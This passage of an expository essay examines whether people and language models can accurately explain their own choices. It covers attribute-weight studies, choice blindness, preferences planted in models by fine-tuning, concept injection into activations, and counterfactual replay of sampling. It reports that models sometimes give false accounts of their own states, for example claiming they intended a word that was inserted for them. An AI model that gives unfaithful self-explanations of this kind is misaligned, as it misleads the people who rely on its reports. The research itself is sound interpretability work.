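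Smith and Miller also called the theory unfalsifiable, since Nisbett and Wilson treated accurate reports as lucky guesses and inaccurate ones as direct support. MacCoun thinks researchers can avoid this by fixing their definitions in advance. Nisbett and Bellows had partly done so in their job application study by predicting that readers would be accurate about their ratings of the candidate's intelligence and inaccurate about their other ratings.

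The statistical complaint was about the same study, in which Nisbett and Bellows, according to MacCoun, ran analyses of variance on average ratings and average reports. An analysis of variance tests whether group averages differ by more than the variation within groups would lead one to expect, and it treats that variation as error. But any individual self-knowledge would appear in the variation within a group. If one reader says the spilled coffee made her like the candidate more, and another who read the same application says it made no difference, the analysis never tests whether the first reader gave the higher rating.

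Smith and Miller obtained the original data and compared each reader's ratings with her own reports. The correlations were small but statistically significant. Readers who said that a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. Nisbett and Wilson had called the accuracy of these reports "literally nil" for every judgment except intelligence. That may be true of the averages, but the reanalysis shows that we can't assume it holds for individuals.

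The result is weaker evidence that people have access to their mental processes than Smith and Miller took it to be. A reader's rating after learning a fact is $Y_i(1) = Y_i(0) + \tau_i$, where $Y_i(0)$ is the rating she would have given without the fact and $\tau_i$ is the fact's effect on her rating. A generous reader might rate the candidate highly with or without the excellent credentials, notice her high rating, and conclude that the credentials must have impressed her. She would strengthen the correlation even though $\tau_i$ is zero for her. Differences in generosity could also hide real self-knowledge, so the small correlations don't show that readers had little of it.

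Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting people according to their explanations and then measuring the average effect in each subgroup. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, describe two studies that took a similar approach and got opposite results. Nicole Dubois and François Le Poultier had teachers evaluate a pupil who had filled in a questionnaire about how far people control what happens to them. Teachers who said they had ignored the questionnaire were the most biased towards pupils who believed in personal control, while those who said they had relied on it heavily showed no such bias. When Pascal Pansu studied business executives judging job applicants, those who said they had considered the questionnaire were the biased ones. However, people give their explanations after seeing the questionnaire, so those who deny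 using one kind of questionnaire answer may differ from those who deny using the other, and random assignment no longer makes the subgroups comparable.

Beauvois and Cambon repeated part of the Nisbett and Bellows study with 96 business students. They told half of the students to form an impression of the candidate and the other half to memorise the details. They calculated the average effect of each of three facts on each of four judgments, and compared these 12 effects with the students' average reports. The correlation was 0.25 among students who had formed an impression and 0.97 among those who had memorised the details. The two groups' reports correlated at 0.85, so the difference in accuracy came mainly from their judgments. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that students who had memorised the details judged the candidate by the same common theories that both groups used to explain themselves.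 If so, their explanations became accurate without any improvement in introspection. Because each correlation is based on averages across students, even 0.97 does not show that any particular student was right.

The dispute stalled in the 1980s. The psychologist Peter White wrote in 1987 that the tests had been inconclusive and that refining them further would probably be an empty exercise. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), who quote White in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, were less pessimistic, but thought researchers had lacked good contrast cases because nobody had established what a genuine introspective report looks like.

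## How accurate are people when each person's choices are modelled separately?

A researcher can learn more about whether one person's explanation is right by having her make dozens of choices between options whose features vary than by running a between-subjects experiment, which can't settle the question. For example, if she regularly gives up a better kitchen for a larger home, size must count more to her than the kitchen. A statistical model uses these trade-offs to estimate an attribute weight for each feature, which is how much that feature counts in her choices. The researcher then asks her how much each feature counted and compares her answers with the weights. The method works on anything that makes choices, including a language model.

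### From choices to weights

Suppose a renter chooses between homes that differ in size, kitchen quality and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1. The simplest model multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

$$V = w_s s + w_k k + w_q q$$

It assumes that she prefers the home with the higher value $V$. For three of her choices, the table gives the scores of the home she took minus the scores of the home she turned down.

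| Choice | Size | Kitchen | Quiet | What follows if she took the home with the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | $w_s > 2w_q$ |
| 2 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.5 | $w_q > 0.8w_k$ |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | $w_k + w_q > w_s$ |

Only the ratios between the weights affect her choices, so we can set $w_s$ to 1. The weight on quiet must then lie between 0.44 and 0.5, and the weight on the kitchen between 0.5 and 0.63.

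Three choices are enough here only because she never slips. Real people do, so researchers let the model choose partly at random:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}$$

When $\beta$ is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she nearly always chooses the home with the higher value. A computer searches for the weights and the $\beta$ that best fit her choices.

Suppose the fitted weights are 1 for size, 0.55 for the kitchen and 0.47 for quiet, and she reports 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. She is right that size mattered most but has the other two in the wrong order, and her report correlates with the fitted weights at 0.62. A correlation ignores overall scale, so she would have scored 1 if she had reported half of each fitted weight.

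### Forty years of mixed results

Comparisons of this kind predate Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, trace them to work around 1970 by Paul Slovic and others, who used linear regression to estimate how much weight people gave each factor and compared the estimates with the weights people stated. After 1977, psychologists used the approach to test whether people have any insight of their own. In a 1982 study that MacCoun describes, Kraut and Lewis warned people beforehand that they would have to say what had influenced their judgments. Reported and actual influence correlated at 0.42. After statistically removing what uninvolved observers expected the influences to be, the researchers found a correlation of 0.15, which was still reliably above zero. Most of the accuracy could therefore have come from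 general theories that an outsider would also have.

Weiss and Brown found less evidence of self-knowledge. Women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other things that might affect it. At the end, their opinions about what had affected their mood differed greatly from the regression weights and were almost the same as outsiders' opinions. But the study was observational, so the regression weights may not have measured causal effects, and the women had to sum up two months from memory.

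Most of this research assumed that everybody adds up all the attributes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) lists Wilson and Stone's 1985 follow-up to the original article among the works that made this assumption. The assumption can make an accurate report look wrong. If someone notices only which home is larger, and not by how much, her choices will look erratic under a model in which every extra square foot matters. MacCoun raised a related worry in 1983, that people might judge a stranger by matching her to a type, such as a librarian. Separate weights for each trait would then not describe how they made the judgment.

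### A hundred choices over nine attributes

Morris and colleagues fitted six models to each person's choices. One was the full weighted sum. Others used shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute the person cares about, or noting only which option is better on each attribute. The full sum best described only 40% of people.

Their five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, with a table showing nine attributes of each. The options were imaginary rental homes in two studies and real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, in another. Choosers then reported how much each attribute had counted and whether they had used each shortcut. At the end of the film study, they had to watch a trailer for one of the films they had picked.

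| Result | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share of people who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and they could get a correlation near 1 just by naming it. Excluding these people lowers the averages only slightly. People might also score well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, so Morris and colleagues recalculated the correlations using only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, but only 0.42 for films. Good films tend to be good in several ways at once, which may make the separate weights harder to estimate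 and to notice.

The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the results for homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the least accurate, at 0.32. The specialists were evidently more pessimistic about self-knowledge than the results on this task justify.

They were about right on the method of choice, however. They predicted that 36% of people would report it correctly, and the average across the three studies was 39%. Morris and colleagues compare the actual figures with a chance level of one in six, which is easy to beat. The full weighted sum fitted 40% of people best, so answering "no shortcuts" for everyone would have been right about 40% of the time. Participants did know something about their method, because people who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to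 report it as people who had not. The models also make mistakes. In tests on simulated choosers, the fitting procedure identified the right shortcuts for roughly 80 to 90% of them. Even so, people knew much more about which attributes mattered to them than about how they had combined those attributes.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of that spread must be measurement error, because a correlation over nine attributes is noisy, but nothing the researchers measured about people explained much of the rest. Neither reasoning ability nor experience with the subject predicted accuracy. Questionnaires on how much insight people think they have did not predict it either, so people's confidence in their self-knowledge is a poor guide to how accurate it is.

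Cash and Oppenheimer object to studies with a hundred or more choices, because fatigue may lead people to base their choices on a single attribute. They had 239 people make only 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, and then do the same with new homes a day or two later. For each attribute, they tested whether people who said they gave it more weight than others did also had a higher fitted weight for it. The correlation averaged 0.54, which isn't directly comparable with the figures above, which compare attributes within one person.

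Cash and Oppenheimer's repeat session also tested whether the fitted weights were a reliable ground truth. Fitted weights from the two sessions correlated at only 0.47, while the weights people stated correlated at 0.76. The fitted weights predicted 93% of the choices used to estimate them but only about 83% of the choices in the other session. People's stated weights did nearly as well on those, predicting about 81%, where guessing would get a third, although the researchers still had to infer from the choices which level of each attribute a person liked best. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute the instability mainly to people applying their preferences inconsistently, but with only 14 choices, a few careless ones could also shift the fitted weights. Either way, some of the disagreement between stated and fitted weights is due to error in the fitted weights.

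### Would an observer do as well?

An accurate report doesn't have to come from introspection. The renter could look back over her choices, see that she kept choosing the larger home, and conclude that size matters to her. Nisbett and Wilson's observers never saw what any particular person did, so they couldn't have learned that person's habits this way.

MacCoun compared participants with observers more fairly. His participants rated how much they would like 32 fictitious people, who covered every combination of five traits with two levels each, such as high or average intelligence. Each observer was paired with one participant, read the same descriptions and heard a recording of that participant making the ratings. Participants' reports of how much each trait influenced their ratings correlated with its actual influence at 0.35 on average, and they were not reliably more accurate than their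 observers. With only 5 to 11 people in each group, though, a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected.

In Morris and colleagues' studies, each observer saw all 100 of one chooser's choices and had to click on the same options. Observers earned more money the more accurately they explained the choices, while choosers had no such incentive. The observers' reports correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with about 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. The choosers were also better at reporting the method, by a smaller margin. An outsider who saw the choices could evidently achieve much, but not all, of the choosers' accuracy about homes.

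So the choosers had information that the observers lacked, but it may not have come from observing their own thinking as they chose. A renter may remember an earlier house hunt, or have a theory about herself, such as that she could never stand a small home. Morris and colleagues think this probably doesn't fully explain the choosers' accuracy, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled their chooser demographically. The second check is weak, because two women of the same age and background can have different theories about themselves. Some people may also have settled on a rule early, such as taking the larger home, and later remembered it. They would then have first-person knowledge of deciding to follow a rule, which is easier to acquire than knowledge of how one's mind weighs nine attributes.

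If choosers and observers were equally accurate, the result would be just as hard to interpret. MacCoun points out that observers may examine their own reactions to the same descriptions, and if those reactions are typical, they will report the right influences. Choosers and observers could then both be introspecting successfully.

People also have an advantage over observers in tests that can be scored without a fitted model. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) had 106 people try to answer general-knowledge questions, predict which of the missed answers they would recognise, and then take a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were more accurate than those of observers who had watched them trying to recall the answers. This shows that people can use information that observers miss when watching them, although knowledge of one's own memory may be easier to get than knowledge of why one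 chose something.

### What the fitted weights can settle

Fitted weights describe a pattern over many choices. Suppose the renter took a home whose modelled value was 0.2 above its rival's, and that $\beta$ is 5. The formula gives a 73% chance of that choice. If the home had scored 0.3 lower on size, the chance would have been 38%. Size made the choice more likely, but the model can't determine whether she would have chosen differently on that occasion. Tian and Pearl's limits on the probability of necessity put the chance that she would have between 48% and 85%. The weights can therefore confirm a general claim such as "I usually go for size", but they give only a range of probabilities for a claim about one choice, such as "I took this one for its size".

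Different processes can also produce the same choices. For example, two renters might choose between pairs of homes that always differ in size, kitchen and quiet, noting only which home is better on each. One renter considers only size. The other gives size a weight of 1, the kitchen 0.4 and quiet 0.3, and adds up the weights for each home. Because 0.4 and 0.3 add up to less than 1, both renters always choose the larger home, so their choices can't show which process each used. A fitting procedure that penalises complexity, as Morris and colleagues' does, will classify both as using size alone. If the second renter truthfully says that she weighed all three attributes, she will be marked wrong about her process, even though her reported weights correlate at 0.99 with the fitted ones. High accuracy about weights is therefore weak evidence of accuracy about the process.

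Morris and colleagues treat their accuracy figures as lower bounds, reasoning that whatever the models miss adds noise. That is reasonable for the nine listed attributes, but not for influences that both the models and the questions left out, such as an option's position on the screen. The researchers randomized positions and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. A weaker bias toward the right-hand option would therefore have counted as noise, and participants weren't asked whether they had one.

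Differences between the tasks largely explain why this result is compatible with those of 1977. The shopper at the stocking table chose once, without warning, and the interviewer asked about an influence she had no reason to consider. The renters read a table naming every attribute they would later be asked about, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real causes are noticeable and plausible, so high correlations in such a task don't contradict them. But the renters' advantage over observers does count against their view that people explain themselves no better than an outsider could. Evans Cameron (2026), in *Thinking About Thinking*, reviewed 108 more recent studies and found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions,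 though they may still miss a great deal.

Real choices seldom come with their attributes listed in a table, and Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences that aren't spelled out. They suggest a harder test, using subtle visual cues that earlier research has shown to alter how people weigh attributes. People would find it difficult to guess this change from common sense, so those who could report it accurately would probably be drawing on more than a theory about themselves.

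## What can be learned by planting a cause the experimenter already knows?

Fitted weights and group averages are estimates, so when an explanation disagrees with them, the estimate may be wrong rather than the explanation. An experimenter can reduce this problem with a planted cause, which is an influence she introduces herself. She can then score an explanation against a cause she already knows.

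Planting a cause doesn't guarantee that it affects behaviour, however. Nisbett and Wilson planted the word pair "ocean-moon", and some of the students who learned it would have named Tide anyway. A planted cause is more informative when the behaviour would have been very unlikely without it, or when the experimenter has ensured that a particular explanation is false.

### Defending a choice one did not make

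Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, did the second of these with a card trick. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked for reasons. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, which summarises the experiment, they swapped the photographs on three of 15 trials, and participants did not report noticing 87% of the swaps at the time. After the experiment, 70% remained undetected. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

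Participants who missed a swap were wrong about which face they had chosen. Some were also wrong about why, because they cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had. If a man picks a woman without earrings and then says he picked her for her earrings, his explanation must be false. A vaguer reason, such as that she looks friendly, is harder to refute, because it may be true of both women and may be why he chose the first. The trick doesn't reveal the cause of his choice, because the swap came after he had chosen and could influence only his explanation.

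*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that comparisons of the reasons people gave for swapped and genuine choices found no significant difference in features such as how certain, specific or emotional the reasons were. A listener therefore can't easily tell from the wording that someone is defending a choice she never made. But a true account and an invented one can sound alike, so the similarity doesn't show that explanations of genuine choices are also invented.

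Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and swapped the chosen photograph on eight of 30 trials. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the swaps and asked which trials were affected, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked out fewer than one normal trial each. Their pupils had also widened more at swapped pictures than at genuine ones, even when they made no comment. Nine of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment said they had thought the swaps were part of it.

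The result was weaker in a second experiment with 23 people and photographs of faces, in which participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They may not have noticed some of the others, though they could also have noticed a swap and later forgotten which trial it was on. With eight swaps, these participants had more chances to become suspicious than those in 2005, so the new figures don't show how many of the original participants knew about the swaps. But a man who noticed the swap and praised the earrings anyway was humouring the experimenter, so he gave a false explanation without being mistaken about himself.

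### Actions prompted through the brain

Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand. After the operation, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which usually can't describe it aloud.

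Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known case in a 1978 book. They flashed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

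His explanation for choosing the chicken was probably right, but his statement about the shed was false. The hemisphere controlling his left hand had received the picture of snow, and the experimenters had included the shovel to match it. The case shows that someone can fill a gap in his knowledge of his own actions without noticing it. But the operation created that gap, so the case can't tell us how often people with intact brains do the same.

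Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992), in *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task*, tried to influence a choice directly. They asked people to wait for the click of a magnetic coil, then choose whether to lift their left or right index finger. When the coil stimulated the motor area on one side of the brain, people who responded within 200 milliseconds more often used the hand on the opposite side. Slower responses showed no bias, and neither did responses to stimulation of the prefrontal area. The subjects were unaware of the bias and still felt they were acting voluntarily.

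If this result is right, a subject who says the stimulation had no influence on which hand she used is wrong about her choices as a whole, though she may be right about any particular movement and right that she decided each time. Suppose the stimulation raised her use of the right hand from 50% to 80% of trials. By Tian and Pearl's limits, between 38% and 63% of her right-hand choices would not have occurred without the stimulation.

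The result may be wrong, though. Later researchers could not reproduce it, and concluded that simple magnetic stimulation of the motor areas is not enough to affect a voluntary choice of movement. *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex* (2019) cites earlier work as showing that such stimulation can't alter the choice without interfering with the sense of volition. Its own experiment, which used a weak electric current instead of a magnetic pulse, found no significant effect on which hand people used. The planted cause may never have worked, so the subjects' belief that they had chosen freely is poor evidence of a false explanation.

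### Preferences planted by training

Experimenters can plant causes in a finished language model by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to adapt the test that Morris and colleagues gave to people choosing homes. They invented 100 buyers, each choosing one kind of thing, and gave each buyer random weights from −100 to +100 on five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo, and because his weights were random, he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each buyer, without ever stating the weights in the training examples.

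The researchers had to check that the models had learned the planted weights. They had the models make new choices as each buyer, then fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute and compared the answers with the fitted weights, because those describe the models' actual choices.

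| Weights that the models reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, reported by the original model without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted, after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted, after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Not planted, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Not planted, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The figures are correlations between reported and fitted weights. The first row shows that common sense was little help in guessing the planted weights. The models also could not infer them from their earlier choices, because each choice and each report took place in a separate session. Morris and colleagues could not rule out that their renters used common sense or inferred their weights from earlier choices.

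A correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so any single report could be far off. The researchers trained the models in reporting by showing them the correct weights for 50 of the buyers, then tested them on the other 50. The training raised the share of variation accounted for to about 55%.

### Did training store a fact about the model?

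Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that these reports may come from stored self-knowledge, without the model monitoring its decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have trained it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the simpler example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, without having inspected its own architecture.

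A model's report from stored knowledge can still be faithful. But if something later changed the model's choices without changing the stored description, the model would keep giving the old report, which would now be false. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) credits Morris and Plunkett with the concern that a model can report an internal state accurately even though the report does not causally depend on that state.

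*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the training on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, to find out whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of a model. A large model learned to make the choices before it could describe them accurately. In a copy saved early in training, the weights fitted to the model's choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with those fitted weights at only 0.25. In a later copy the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included a report.

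They then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same buyer, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate reporters, which averaged 0.34 on a scale where 1 means identical, than in the inaccurate ones, which averaged 0.08. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share.

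These results count against the idea that accurate reporters store one copy of the preference for choosing and a separate copy for reporting. They don't show that the model observes its own decisions, because a single stored fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", could guide both its choices and its reports. The two groups' scores also overlap, so Atkinson and colleagues' method can't reliably classify an individual model.

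### Concepts injected into activations

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided the problem of stored facts by planting something while the model was running. He recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread", for example, and subtracted the average of its activations for other words. The difference, $v$, is a pattern that represents bread. He then added it to the activations in one layer while the model answered a different question:

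$$h^{l} \leftarrow h^{l} + \alpha v$$

As before, $h^{l}$ is a token's list of numbers after layer $l$, while $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the experimenters told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to say yes and identify the concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it might have detected only that it had started to write about bread.

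Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make it more inclined to say yes. On one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, a model denied detecting an injected thought but mentioned the concept in the same answer, saying that the ocean remained calm. The successful reports included details that Lindsey could not check, such as a claim that the thought seemed overly intense, and he warns that the models may have made these up.

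These trials test whether a model can report a state, not whether it can explain why it did something. Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to choice blindness. He wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident. If he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it tended to say it had meant the word, which was false because Lindsey had written it. The text was the same in both cases, so the different answers show that the model's response depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

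Singh and colleagues question what the models detect in the first kind of trial. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations alone. Two open models that reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often called these trials injections too. Even when "manipulated prompt" was offered as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. The models' reports of injections may therefore have meant only that something was unusual.

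This is good evidence against taking "someone altered my activations" at face value. It is weaker evidence against a claim such as "I am thinking about bread more than I should be", because a prompt about an obsession with bread could also make that true. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own thoughts without knowing where they came from. They could not test Lindsey's Claude models, which may do better. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) draws a more favourable conclusion from its own injection experiments, which is that models process information about their internal state before they answer.

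### Changes that models did not report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models from seven families. He altered a model's activations on some runs, and on matched sham runs he asked the same questions but changed nothing. He then compared the model's answers within each pair. A model that can tell the difference should give a stronger indication of a change on the altered run. In 11,216 pairs from two of the models, this happened 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a smaller test, none of the eight did reliably better than guessing.

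On every run that Ferrara could score, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, reported no change, so it was wrong on every altered run and right on every sham. Mistral-7B reported a change on 95% of altered runs, which would look excellent on its own, but it also reported one on 90% of shams.

The activations did contain the information. Ferrara trained simple classifiers to tell altered runs from shams, and on new activations they were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. In later layers, closer to the model's output, they made no errors on the 48 test examples. Qwen's stated confidence also differed, averaging 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on shams, even though Qwen always answered no.

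Models can learn to report such changes. After Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to do this, it classified 100 altered runs and 100 shams without a mistake. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes similar work by Rivera and Africa, whose trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, none of which had appeared in training. But Singh and colleagues caution that training may give a model a new mechanism for this one task. These results therefore aren't evidence that the original models could monitor themselves.

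Ferrara's result doesn't contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara's models were smaller, with at most 15 billion parameters, and most of the changes did not correspond to any concept a model could name. A model might also fail to report a change because the change hardly affects what it is doing. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) partly addresses this objection. An injected pattern representing pain changed a model's behaviour and was still readable at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet the model reported the pattern more often than in matched control runs in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

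### Are planted causes like ordinary ones?

Swapping a person's choice or adding a pattern to a model's activations creates a situation that doesn't normally occur. Lindsey accepts that injection is an unnatural setting for a model and that it is unclear how his results carry over to ordinary use. An injected concept may be easier to notice than an ordinary influence because it doesn't fit the conversation, or harder to report because nothing in training has prepared the model to describe it.

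The most direct reply comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who also tested the models on weights they had not planted. They had the models choose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and fitted weights to those choices. Training the models to report their weights made them better at describing these weights too, although the training examples covered only planted ones (last two rows of the table).

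Common sense could explain some of this accuracy, though. A model may guess that Valjean would want a cheap cereal, then use that guess both to choose for him and to describe his preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suspect something similar, because most of their models' reports were better than chance before any fine-tuning. The improvement after training is harder to explain this way, but the models may have learned to express their guesses better on the numerical scale. Comparing the model with an observer could help separate these possibilities. If a second model with the same training in reporting described the first model's weights equally well, the first model's accuracy would not require special access to itself.

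Song and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in 2025 on ordinary judgments about grammar. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers did. The result gives no evidence that the models used their own probabilities to answer, although models trained on similar text may judge grammar so similarly that a small advantage would be hard to detect.

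## What does being able to rerun a model add?

If the experimenters retested a student a week after the student learned "ocean-moon", the student would remember the first session. A language model's weights, however, don't change between prompts, so a tester who enters the same prompt with the same settings in a new session restores nearly everything the first answer depended on, apart from the random numbers that picked the tokens. Nothing from the first trial carries over unless the service adds notes from earlier chats to the prompt.

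The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, likens being able to rerun a model to owning a time machine. If a house burned down after a grease fire and a lightning strike, we would have to go back in time and prevent one of them to find out whether it made a difference. With a model, we can run the same input again with one thing changed. Yetman is writing about changes to a model's activations, but the comparison also works for changes to a prompt. How much a tester can learn from a rerun depends on how they handle the randomness in the model's outputs.

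### One answer or many

The simplest method is to have the program always take the most likely token. The model then gives one answer with the expert's sentence in the prompt and one without it, so the tester sees both potential outcomes. But this is a crude measure of the sentence's effect. On a question with two options, raising the probability of X from 5% to 45% would not change the answer, but raising it from 49% to 51% would.

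Sampling many answers measures the shift itself. Researchers call a sentence like the expert's a cue. If the model answers X in 27 of 30 runs with the cue and in 6 of 30 without it, the estimated effect is 90% minus 20%, or 70 percentage points. With so few runs, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 points, but 300 runs of each kind would narrow the uncertainty to about 6 points either way. Every run uses the same model and the same question, so this estimate doesn't mix different individuals as the average in the word-pair study does.

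Even so, each sampled answer came from a run either with the cue or without it, and nobody saw what the same run would have produced in the other condition. If we treat the percentages as exact, Tian and Pearl's limits put the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an answer of X given with the cue would have been different without it, between 0.7/0.9 and 0.8/0.9, or about 0.78 and 0.89. Between 21 and 24 of the 27 answers would therefore have been different without the cue. If the model's explanation for one of them is that the expert made no difference, that explanation is probably wrong. The range is narrow only because the effect is large. If the cue had raised the probability of X from 50% to 60%, the limits would be 0.17 and 0.83.

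### Replaying the same random numbers

A tester can go further by keeping the random numbers and changing only the prompt. One way to sample a token is to add a random number $g_t$ to the logarithm of each token's probability $p_t$ and take the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t \left(\log p_t + g_t\right)$$

If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, the program picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. All the randomness is in the $g_t$, so anyone who knows them can work out what the program would have picked under different probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea independently.

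In two runs of the example above, where Y is the only other option, X has a probability of 0.9 with the cue and 0.2 without it.

| | Random numbers for X and Y | Totals with the cue | Totals without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.4 and 0.9 | X 0.29, Y −1.40: answer X | X −1.21, Y 0.68: answer Y |
| Second run | 2.1 and 0.3 | X 1.99, Y −2.00: answer X | X 0.49, Y 0.08: answer X |

The first answer depended on the cue and the second did not. Over many such runs, 78% of the X answers would depend on the cue, which is the bottom of the range. Removing the cue only makes X less likely, so with this sampler it can never turn a Y into an X. The program therefore guarantees the monotonicity assumption, which was hard to defend for students.

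A different sampler can give a different result from the same probabilities. Suppose the program divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per option, each as long as that option's probability, and picks the option whose segment contains a random number. Suppose also that the model can answer only X or Z with the cue, and only X or Y without it. If the segments are in the order X, Y, Z, then 78% of the X answers depend on the cue, but if the order is Y, X, Z, then 89% do. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that no amount of ordinary data can show which mechanism is in use, because they all produce the same answers equally often.

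One argument for the Gumbel method is that psychologists have long modelled human choice as a score for each option plus independent noise. If a language model's sampler has that form and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. But *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token the model produced. In the example, a fresh run without the cue gives X 20% of the time, while a replay of a run that gave X repeats it 22% of the time.

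A tester who knows which sampler produced an answer, and has its random numbers, can work out what that program would have done. But it would be strange if the truth of "the expert swayed me" depended on the order in which a program lists its options. The range from 0.78 to 0.89 is a safer basis for judging the explanation because it holds whichever sampler the program uses.

Replaying a longer text takes more than reusing the starting seed, because an edited text may contain a different number of tokens. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random-number generator at every token. They had Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. When they renamed her Maeve and replayed the random numbers, the story stayed the same until she sighted the island, then ended with her lost love returning to her. With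 fresh random numbers, the renamed story diverged from the original after a few words. The name evidently affected the ending on that run, but one replay can't show that the name Maeve generally leads to happier endings. The two versions also become less closely matched once their wording diverges, because the saved random numbers then apply to different choices.

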